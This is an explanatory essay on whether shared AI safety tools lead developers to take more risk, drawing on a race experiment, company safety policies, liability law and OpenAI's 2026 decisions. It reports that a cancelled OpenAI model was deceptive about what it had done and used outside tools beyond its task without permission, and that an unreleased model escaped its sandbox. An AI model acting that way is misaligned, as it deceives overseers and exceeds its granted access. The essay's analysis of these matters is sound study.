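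Military AI is closer to the nuclear case. An army's autonomous weapons might deter an enemy even while switched off. A lock that made commanders more confident in their control could lead them to put these weapons on patrol. Other states would find this hard to check, because a satellite can photograph a missile without its warhead but can't show whether a drone's software is waiting for a human order.

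A coded lock also solves only part of the AI problem. It keeps unauthorised people from using a weapon, but an AI system, unlike a warhead, has behaviour of its own that can go wrong, so it might cause a disaster even while authorised users were running it as intended. A lock also protects a stolen AI system less well than a stolen warhead. Tampering with a warhead may trigger a mechanism that ruins it, but a thief who copies a model's files can keep trying to break the lock on one copy after another.

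## Do AI developers, or people playing them, take more risk when danger falls?

Some evidence is closer to AI than the earlier cases of drivers, patients and nuclear planners. It comes from an experiment in which volunteers played rival AI developers for money, and from what AI companies have released, delayed and cancelled.

### A race for a prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one, so players did not know which round would be the last. The expected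 length was nine rounds.

The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it. Players also earned a few points each round.

| Points for the round | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe always paid more within a round, but at the end of the race the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

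Only their own recklessness endangered these players, unlike the rivals in most of the race models. A setback did not harm the opponent, and a player who lost the race kept their points and faced no risk.

They still had good reason to care about the maximum. Two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 points each if the maximum was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. But a single Unsafe round was enough to beat an opponent who always chose Safe. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, it would raise a player's expected earnings from about 59 points to about 99, so even the most dangerous version gave players a reason to take some risk.

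### How the players responded to danger

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs and leaves out the first round.

| Maximum risk | Players | Share of choices that were Unsafe | Chance of a setback for a winner who chose Unsafe that often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

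The prediction registered before data collection was that players would choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, but the two groups behaved almost identically. Players' general attitude to risk, measured before the race by a choice among gambles, did not predict how they played either.

If a safety tool had cut the maximum chance of a setback from 90% to 60%, a typical winner who changed nothing would have seen their own chance fall from about 51% to 34%. To cancel that gain through risk compensation, players would have had to choose Unsafe 85% of the time. The group with the 60% maximum chose it 56% of the time, so on average players kept the whole gain. The groups were small enough that a true difference of several percentage points could have been missed, but not one of nearly 30.

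Players in the 10% group did choose Unsafe more often, which looks like mild risk compensation, but the evidence for it is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han added this group after seeing that the first two had not behaved as their original model predicted, and ran it between November 2024 and July 2025, after the others had finished. About 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group. The difference was barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, and was not significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex, attitude to risk and partners' influence on each other.

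Even if the difference is real, it offsets little of the safety gain. Cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10% would lower a typical winner's chance of a setback from 33.5% to 5.6% if nothing else changed, and to 6.4% with the extra Unsafe choices, which undo about 3% of the reduction. The design also left little room for a larger offset, because a player with the 10% maximum who always chose Unsafe faced only a 10% risk.

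The opponent's last move seems to have mattered more than the size of the danger. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han found this only after their main prediction had failed, and they caution that it does not prove one move caused the next. When they allowed for some pairs being bolder overall than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was just short of statistical significance.

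The paper's evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than its title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two full versions of the analysis. It did not hold for players who had just chosen Unsafe, and a simpler version showed a slight tendency in the opposite direction. A player who was behind also faced less danger, since only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. In a real AI race, a developer that is behind could still be harmed by its own disasters.

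If developers behaved like these players, a shared safety tool would do little to change their pace, while seeing a rival speed up might do more. But it is a large step from strangers playing for a few pounds to AI developers. Each group also faced one level of danger throughout, so no player experienced a drop in risk partway through a race, as a developer receiving the tool would.

### Language models play the same game

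Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the game and compared their play with that of the human players and with a theoretical model by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. At the theoretical model's main settings, Unsafe choices make up 98% of play when the maximum is 60% and about 2% when it is 90%. People showed no comparable drop, and the language models differed widely.

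The last column below shows how much of the safety gain extra Unsafe choices would cancel if a safety tool had caused the fall in the maximum from 90% to 60%.

| Player | Unsafe choices at 90% | At 60% | At 10% | Offset when the maximum falls from 90% to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.4% | 55.8% | 64.0% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.5% | 15.1% | 12.3% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 56.7% | 49.6% | 57.7% | none |
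| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.9% | 72.3% | 100.0% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.9% | 80.1% | 100.0% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 62.6% | 70.8% | 83.8% | 26% |

Each model's figure comes from only ten races, so small differences mean little. The three Gemini models took more risk as the danger fell, but this only partly offset the drop in danger. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum chance of a setback was 10%, yet its own chance was 10%, compared with about 49% at the highest maximum.

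Claude Opus 5 more than offset the added safety. It chose Unsafe almost never when the maximum risk was 90% and almost always when it was 10%, so a winner's chance of a setback rose from nearly zero to about 10% as the game became safer. This also earned it slightly more, because at a 10% maximum two players who both choose Unsafe expect 61 points each, compared with 59 if both play Safe. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, had little caution to give up. In theory, too, the offset depends on how much restraint players have to lose.

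These results are doubtful evidence of how companies would behave. Pham and colleagues tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time, and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Its choices also depended on whether the letter P or Q stood for Safe. For other models, describing the company's executive in the prompt as risk-seeking instead of cautious raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's response to danger in this game may therefore depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

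Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, in which GPT-5 nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.4 nano chose it between 84% and 87% of the time at every group size. Risk-taking did not rise steadily with the number of players, although the payoffs and prompts also changed with that number.

### When danger held OpenAI back

Company behavior is recorded less clearly than choices in a game, but OpenAI's actions between August and September 2026, listed in the table, are unusually well documented.

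| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused work on its coming model Astra wherever security controls fell short |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 1 September | Rated Astra "Critical", its highest level of danger in cybersecurity |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections |
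| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The last decision is the clearest case of danger stopping a release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model had fallen short on safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) gives the reasons that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal. The model did not follow its operators' instructions closely enough, and it was more deceptive about what it had and had not done. It also used outside tools and services beyond what its task required, without asking permission.

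OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. OpenAI held back a stronger model than the one it was selling, which is restraint as this subject defines it. If a rival had given OpenAI a reliable cure for deception at that moment, the cure would have removed much of the reason for holding the model back. Feaver had the same worry about giving coded locks to a state that kept its warheads in storage.

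Fear of disaster may not fully explain the cancellation. An assistant that hides its mistakes and acts without permission is also a bad product, and customers who let it operate their computers would soon notice. OpenAI also kept its place in the market despite losing an upgrade, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two smaller GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation.

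The August pauses show restraint at an earlier stage, in training. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which developers test software, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI tested it soon afterwards and could not rule out that it had reached the Critical level, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards.

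According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold while researchers used smaller runs to test their safeguards and look for evidence of alignment. OpenAI said the new security work had cost a great deal and delayed its research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company gave no date for restarting the run.

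In May 2024, Trammell thought that fear of disaster was doing little to restrain developers. By August 2026, it was delaying at least one company's largest training run. The delays were short compared with the year or two of pacing that some people in the industry have proposed, and outsiders cannot tell how long OpenAI would have waited if the work on safeguards had gone badly.

Rivals limit how long a company will hold back alone. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with competing laboratories, although agreement would be hard to reach. OpenAI has also said it will press for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. These plans fit the experiment's most robust pattern, that players were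 more likely to choose Safe when their opponent had just done so.

Siddiqui also reported that heavy use of Astra had strained OpenAI's computing power so much that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Such a shortage acts like a performance ceiling, so a better safety tool would bring little extra speed unless it also saved computing power, as some might. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system, which watches models for signs of unauthorised behaviour, used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. Another method that did the same job with 5% would free 15 units of computing power for every 100 units of monitored work, which the company could put towards more safety or more capability.

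### A safeguard, then a stronger model

GPT-6 Astra went on sale less than four weeks after OpenAI first said that it might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the model's Critical rating on 1 September. Two days later, the company's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra its most capable widely released model and described stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. OpenAI released this more dangerous model after strengthening its safeguards.

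According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), other companies followed the same order in 2025, adding protections against a possible danger and then releasing the model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any earlier model because it could not rule out that further tests would show the model to be dangerous. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. Several developers also began using filters that block harmful questions and answers about weapons.

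The order of events in such cases doesn't show whether they are risk compensation. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because it had built Astra, whereas the Munich taxi drivers got anti-lock brakes first and then changed how they drove. If a danger leads a company to build a safeguard, we would expect a release soon afterwards whether or not the company is taking more risk than before.

Whether a safeguard reduces danger depends on what the company would have done without it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model already on sale carries a 1% chance of disaster in a year, and that a new model carries 8% without the safeguard and 2% with it. If the company would have released the new model anyway, the safeguard cut the danger from 8% to 2%. If it would have kept selling the old model, the safeguard raised the danger from 1% to 2%. An outsider can't tell which happened from the safeguard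 and the release alone, because they are the same in both cases.

OpenAI's rules forbid releasing a model at this level without adequate protection, which suggests that it would have kept Astra back if it hadn't had the safeguards. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra three weeks later makes that more believable. But if OpenAI had wanted badly enough to sell Astra, it might have waited a few months and then relaxed its rules. In that case the release would have happened anyway, and the safeguards made it safer.

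Better evidence would come from a safeguard that reached different developers at different times for reasons unrelated to their plans. Researchers could then compare release dates and the danger of each model, much as economists compared American states before and after their seat-belt laws. A safeguard given by a competitor might meet this condition, because the competitor would choose when to give it. Researchers would have to follow releases for more than a few months, and they would need the recipient's internal test results to know whether its new models were more dangerous once the safeguard was in place.

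### Did human feedback speed up the race?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has a much longer record than any of these safeguards. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an influential version in 2017 as a way to train systems towards goals that are hard to write down. Rival laboratories shared this safety tool early and all went on to use it.

Critics argue that training models with human feedback, which was meant to make AI safer, mainly brought dangerous systems closer by speeding up the race. A raw language model continues whatever text it receives, and it may ramble, insult the user or ignore the request. Human feedback helped turn such models into polite assistants that companies could sell. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, competitors hurried out chatbots of their own, and money from investors and customers then paid for larger models.

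Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, replied in a 2023 essay. He thought RLHF had added little to the commercial value of AI up to then, because developers could get most of the benefit by training models to imitate good answers and patching the obvious faults. He argued that somebody would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate what the models could do, so progress would have come later and more suddenly.

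His point about other methods is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened in 2022 with a chatbot trained another way. If somebody would have done the work anyway, the harm is limited to how much sooner safety researchers made it happen. Even a year might matter if safety researchers would have used it well. But a developer that got both its caution and its better product from the same method could hardly have had one without the other, so critics need to show that the world would have been safer with cruder chatbots.

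Much of the dispute concerns capability spillover rather than risk compensation, though Trammell suspects risk compensation also played a part. If RLHF worked mainly by making a better product, sharing it would speed up even a reckless rival, whereas risk compensation occurs only if the rival was holding back.

### What the companies' policies allow

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that ties protection to how dangerous a model might be. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must minimize that risk while the model is still in development, even if it doesn't plan a release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets AI Safety Levels, which depend partly on what a model can do with chemical, biological, radiological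 and nuclear knowledge. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses Critical Capability Levels, with an early warning before a model reaches one.

Like Gan's cap on the hazard, such rules limit danger but not capability, so a company given a shared safeguard could release earlier, by the time it would have needed to build its own. These rules resemble the target level of risk that Wilde attributed to drivers, except that the company has written its target down.

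The limit depends partly on judgment. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. Leaders who want to release a model might judge a weaker safeguard sufficient when a competitor is close behind.

Some versions of these policies also let a company lower its protections in response to a rival's actions. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the company may reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar exception for cases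 where a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections. Under Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The argument for these exceptions is that one company's protections achieve less when the public is already exposed to a rival's unprotected system. The players in the experiment followed similar logic when they answered an Unsafe move with one of their own. OpenAI's last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it allows a company to drop to just above the least careful developer, which would be a large drop in protection if that developer's protection is very weak.

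These exceptions give a developer a selfish reason to share its safeguards. If a rival releases a strong model without them, several companies could lower their own standards, but they have no grounds to do so if the model has the shared protection. Sharing might still lead the rival to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. But if the rival was about to release anyway, sharing protects people from the rival's model and reduces the developer's own temptation to cut its safeguards.

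Companies rewrite these policies often, so an exception may not last into the next version. OpenAI's leaders said in August 2026 that they were preparing a new version of the framework. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run before continuing it. That would move the decision from release to training, when rivals can see much less. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

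Legal duties are harder to relax than voluntary rules, because a company can decide that a careless competitor justifies loosening its own rules but can't exempt itself from the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act and exists alongside the company's voluntary rules.

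## How could shared tools raise the safety bar, and on what terms?

Courts, regulators and customers can hardly demand a safety tool that only one developer knows how to build. Once that developer shares the tool, they can ask why others aren't using it. Optimists about sharing expect this pressure to raise the safety bar, with recipients adopting the tool partly because going without it has become hard to defend.

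### When a safeguard becomes cheap

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for negligence. A person who skips a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the harm it guards against multiplied by the chance of that harm. Suppose, hypothetically, that a monitoring system would prevent $20 million of expected harm. A developer that would have to spend $50 million inventing the system is not negligent for doing without it. If a rival publishes the system and installing it costs $5 million, the same omission becomes negligent.

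Hand had reasoned similarly in 1932, in a case about the tugboat T.J. Hooper. The Hooper and another tug lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so their masters missed the forecasts that sent other tugs to shelter. Only one line of tugs routinely supplied radios, so the owners had followed the custom of the trade. Hand held them liable anyway, because a reliable set was cheap and a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a new device.

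By this reasoning, one developer's use of a shared safeguard could be enough to make it a legal duty for the others. But a plaintiff also has to show that the safeguard would have prevented the harm, which is easier for a weather forecast than for a method that makes a model somewhat less likely to deceive. Courts also act only after someone has suffered a loss and sued, so lawsuits would be no help against a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

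Negligence law also does little about risk compensation. The legal economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that negligence law can make people careful without stopping them from doing a dangerous activity too often, because someone who took due care is not liable for the accidents that happen anyway. A developer that installs a shared tool and then doubles its releases has taken due care with each release, so it is not liable for the additional accidents.

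Strict liability, which makes a developer pay for the harm it causes however careful it was, would also cover harm from the extra releases. In the dangerous valley example, a release earned the developer 5 units, and a disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm, 100 of them to the developer itself. A tool that cut the chance of disaster to 2% made the release worthwhile, because the developer's own expected loss was only 2 units. A negligence rule would not change that, since using the tool would count as taking care. Under strict liability, the developer's expected loss would be 20, so it would hold back. This works only if the developer can pay. If it would go bankrupt after paying less than 150 of the 900 units lost by others, the release would still be worthwhile.

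### From one company's practice to a rule

Making a protection cheap is not enough to get people to use it. Volvo let other carmakers use its patent on the three-point seat belt, yet most American drivers did not wear seat belts until states made it compulsory. A regulator can require a safeguard before anyone gets hurt.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025. The code asks developers of the most capable models for a "state of the art" safety framework, meaning one at the leading edge of research and practice. When a developer publishes a better safeguard, the code's requirements can therefore rise without anyone amending it. But other developers can object that the new method is unproven or doesn't suit their models, and officials would have to answer case by case. Signing the code is also optional,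 and Meta refused.

Safety frameworks are the clearest AI example of a practice that spread between rivals and became law. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. In September 2025, California made publishing one a legal duty for the largest developers. Companies adopted the same kind of document, but they remained free to loosen what it said, including when a rival was less careful.

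In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that a federal framework should take over recent and pending state laws (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A company that already meets a standard may want the law to impose it on rivals, who would have to spend money to catch up. Giving away a tool and then lobbying for a law that requires it could therefore benefit the company commercially as well as improve safety.

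Government testing before release has spread too. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the US Commerce Department's testing centre since 2024, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that those three companies had joined them. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the May 2026 agreements also allow tests after a model is in use. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's priorities, so a practice can become universal while its requirements for companies change.

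A safety standard is much less useful if it isn't public. In August 2026 the leading companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework under which the government can review their most advanced models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Smaller laboratories can't build towards a standard they haven't read, and a court or a customer can't cite it. In their September *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates asked President Trump to release the framework.

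### What buyers, insurers and auditors can ask for

Customers could write a safeguard into a contract long before a legislature acts, but they mostly ask for safeguards that protect themselves. A company that lets an AI agent work on its files wants one that won't delete them. It has less reason to pay for a filter that stops strangers from getting help with a weapon.

Text watermarking is a case where customers resisted a protection. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognise a model's writing. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a working method but had not released it. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it marked their text and a rival's chatbot did not. Google made its own watermarking method freely available that October, which removed the cost of inventing one but did not address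 OpenAI's worry about losing customers to a rival without watermarks.

Insurers have a broader interest, because they may have to pay for harm to other people. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many insurers refused to sell cyber insurance to firms that protected their accounts with only a password. An insurer could also charge a developer for each release, or for more capable systems. That would make extra risk-taking more expensive, as strict liability would, but only for disasters small enough to insure.

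Auditors can raise the safety bar by working for several rival developers. An auditor that has seen a good safeguard at one laboratory can ask the next why it lacks one, without revealing whose idea it was.

### Does a higher bar slow the race?

Each of these routes could make every developer use a tool without making any of them slow down. Gan's model of three competing laboratories quantifies the difference between using a tool and slowing down. In the model, a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three, and each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a given rival to the commercial prize by about 1.08.

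The 75% chance of catastrophe in his baseline is illustrative and comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that scenario, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing the best experts in every field in 18 months.

A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month would lower the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories (3), r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how strongly an early arrival affects who wins (0.075), and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories have at stake (0.5). The hurdle comes to 8.25% a month, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of it. If one rule set the pace for all three, nobody could gain on anybody else, and the hurdle would be r alone, or 0.25%.

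The safety bar does not appear in either hurdle, and raising it makes laboratories slightly less patient, for the same reason that more productive safety research did. The table shows the effect of requiring every laboratory to spend a given share of its computing power on safety. The third column comes from solving Gan's equations with the pace held fixed.

| Computing power for safety | Computing power the laboratories put into research | Catastrophe if they had kept research at 50% | Catastrophe after they respond | Catastrophe at the best common pace |
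|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 45.9% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Raising the safety share from 5% to 25% removes 21 points of risk. It would have removed 29 if the laboratories had not sped up, so the speed-up offsets about a quarter of the reduction. The two firms on the frontier curve, by contrast, turned their whole safety gain into performance. A higher bar is therefore worth having in this model even though it doesn't slow anyone down.

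The last row also shows a weakness of the model. The laboratories use 25% of their computing power for safety and 75% for research, which leaves none for customers, because the model gives them no revenue to lose. Real companies would care about that loss. If each laboratory kept the 45% that customers got at the start, research would fall to 30%, the journey would take 21 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 36%. So a bar that takes a lot of computing power to meet can slow research.

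A safety bar slows developers less if a shared tool makes it cheap to meet. A law that required monitoring as costly as OpenAI's would slow every developer that had to pay for it. If one of them then shared a much cheaper version, they could all go faster while meeting the same bar. But a legislature might never have set the bar so high without a cheap way to meet it.

The comparison between 53.6% and 4.1% makes the common pace look better than it is, because that pace is close to a standstill. Under the best common rule with a 5% safety share, the laboratories put only 0.06% of their computing power into research and take 69 months. When Gan tried a rule that could delay arrival by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe was 47%, not far below the chance with a 25% safety share and no limit on pace.

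The two measures work much better together. Solving Gan's equations with a 25% safety share and a one-year delay gives about a 16% chance of catastrophe. Spending five times as much on safety makes the laboratories learn about 1.6 times as fast, and the delay gives them 30 months to learn instead of 18, so they finish with about 2.7 times as much safety knowledge.

These results depend on a very high chance of catastrophe at full speed. If that chance is 25%, a common pace lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 points rather than 69. A racing laboratory's hurdle is then about 7 times the common rule's, rather than 33 times.

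In Gan's model, sharing capability findings can slow the race, but sharing only safety tools leaves laboratories competing for the prize. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead and each one's research would move the whole industry forward, so they would choose the common pace by themselves. Gan treats this as an ideal case because real publications are delayed, leave out private work and reach foreign rivals.

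### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the American government's main attempt to set a safety bar for all the leading AI companies. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because that is the president's preferred name for it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

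Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and that keep the models from hacking into systems
- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure somebody fixes any problems
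- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports

Gan concludes that the Accord will not slow the race. It is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not address how fast the companies develop. In his model, each laboratory faces the same hurdle as before and still puts half its computing power into research. The audits can lower the danger only by increasing safety work or making it more productive, and the laboratories offset part of either gain. He says that turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still let each company choose its own speed.

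The quoted text supports this reading, since the auditor checks whether the controls are operating as intended and none of the layers sets a level of danger at which a company has to stop.

The promise to fix problems may have more effect than Gan's model allows. Gan treats safety as a fixed share of computing power, so an audit can't delay anything. In practice, a company that finds a serious fault may have to delay an AI model until it has a remedy. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on television that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". But OpenAI made that decision under its own rules. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what the Accord asks, or had promised to. The Accord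 would therefore have the most effect on whichever signatory had been doing the least.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and share best practices, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). These meetings give rivals a regular way to share safety tools. Neither the four layers nor the agreement to meet sets conditions on how recipients use tools shared this way.

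The same government is unlikely to limit the speed of AI development soon. On the day of the signing, Trump said he would never stifle the technology's growth. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race would reduce the danger.

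### Trading knowledge for restraint

If no government will limit the recipient, the giver could ask for a limit in return for the tool. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models such a bargain between two states. Each state's discoveries arrive at random and add to its stock of knowledge. A new technology brings an immediate benefit but may harm both states when one of them first deploys it. The first state to reach a major milestone gets a large prize. Under the bargain, the lagging state gives up one line of technology and the leading state shares discoveries from other lines.

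The laggard gets the leader's discoveries without repeating the work behind them, and it avoids the leader's mistakes because the leader has already tested what it shares. The leader no longer has a rival close behind, so it has more time to consider a risky technology before deploying it.

The pact needs no outside enforcement because the laggard can resume the race if the leader stops sharing, and the knowledge it has already received keeps it close enough for that threat to matter. Cash payments don't sustain the pact in this way. If the leader pays in instalments, it will eventually be so far ahead that the laggard can no longer compete, and the leader will then have no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing.

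Whether a pact is possible depends on the gap between the two states. When small advances are worth little, a leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if the laggard is far enough behind. When small advances and the final prize are both valuable, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. So if the rewards of winning are high, the gap can't be too small or too large. Stafford and Trager also found that a pact can hold when neither side can observe the other perfectly.

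One historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states with nuclear weapons help others with civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to build weapons. About 40 countries could build them, and nine have. The civilian help seems to have been one reason Egypt and Ukraine chose not to have them, although alliances mattered too. Critics reply that the same help spread knowledge useful for weapons, much as sharing AI safety tools could spread knowledge that improves AI capabilities.

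The pact prevents risk compensation only in the line of technology that the laggard has given up. A laggard that promised not to train models above a certain size could still respond to a shared safety tool by taking more risks when it deploys smaller ones.

Stafford and Trager do not model spending on safety, and a safety tool could make the bargain they describe harder to keep. Suppose racing would bring the laggard a gain of 10 and a 20% chance of a disaster in which it loses 60. Racing is then worth −2, and the laggard stays out without any deal. A tool that cuts the chance of disaster to 5% makes racing worth 7. A leader that gives the tool away would then have to keep supplying knowledge worth at least 7 to the laggard to keep it out of the race.

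The leader would have more leverage over the laggard if the tool needed regular updates or the leader ran it as a service, because the leader could then stop supplying it. The leader can't take back a published method. But a rival state would probably distrust a safeguard that its competitor could switch off, as Pakistan did.

### Waiting until the tool is strong enough

A giver could also wait until it has a tool so effective that even a full response leaves people safer. In the two-state race in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, at enmity 0.3, disaster occurred 3.7% of the time when each full-strength attempt carried a 25% danger and neither state made one. If a tool led both states to go to full strength, it would have to cut the danger of each attempt to about 3.5%, a reduction of about 86%, to bring the total back to 3.7%.

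If each new method removed 30% of the danger, it would take six of them. Publishing only the first two would leave the danger of an attempt at about 12%, and the race would end in disaster about 13% of the time. So the giver would do better to wait and release all six together.

Waiting to share safety methods works only if the giver leaves them unused until then, because a giver that alone had a better tool took more risks and made the race more dangerous. A company that has paid for a safety method is unlikely to leave it unused for years. The rival may also find the same methods while the giver waits.

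Waiting for a better tool to share is a mistake if the rivals aren't showing restraint. At enmity 0.6, even a much weaker tool made a disaster less likely, so a giver that waited would lose that protection and gain nothing. AI companies' restraint probably changes from year to year.

### Audits and limits

A giver that shares a tool now can attach conditions instead. The release example shows which conditions keep extra risk-taking from offsetting the tool's benefit. In that example, the yearly danger was 18.3% before a tool halved the danger of each release.

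| Condition on the recipient | What it could still do | Chance of a disaster in the year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Make twenty releases at 1% each | 18.2% |
| An auditor confirms that no release carries more than 1% | Make twenty releases at 1% each | 18.2% |
| At most ten releases | Build more capable systems, which carry 2% each even with the tool | 18.3% |
| At most ten releases, none above 1% | Nothing riskier | 9.6% |
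| A yearly danger of at most 10% | Ten releases at 1%, or five at 2% | 9.6% |

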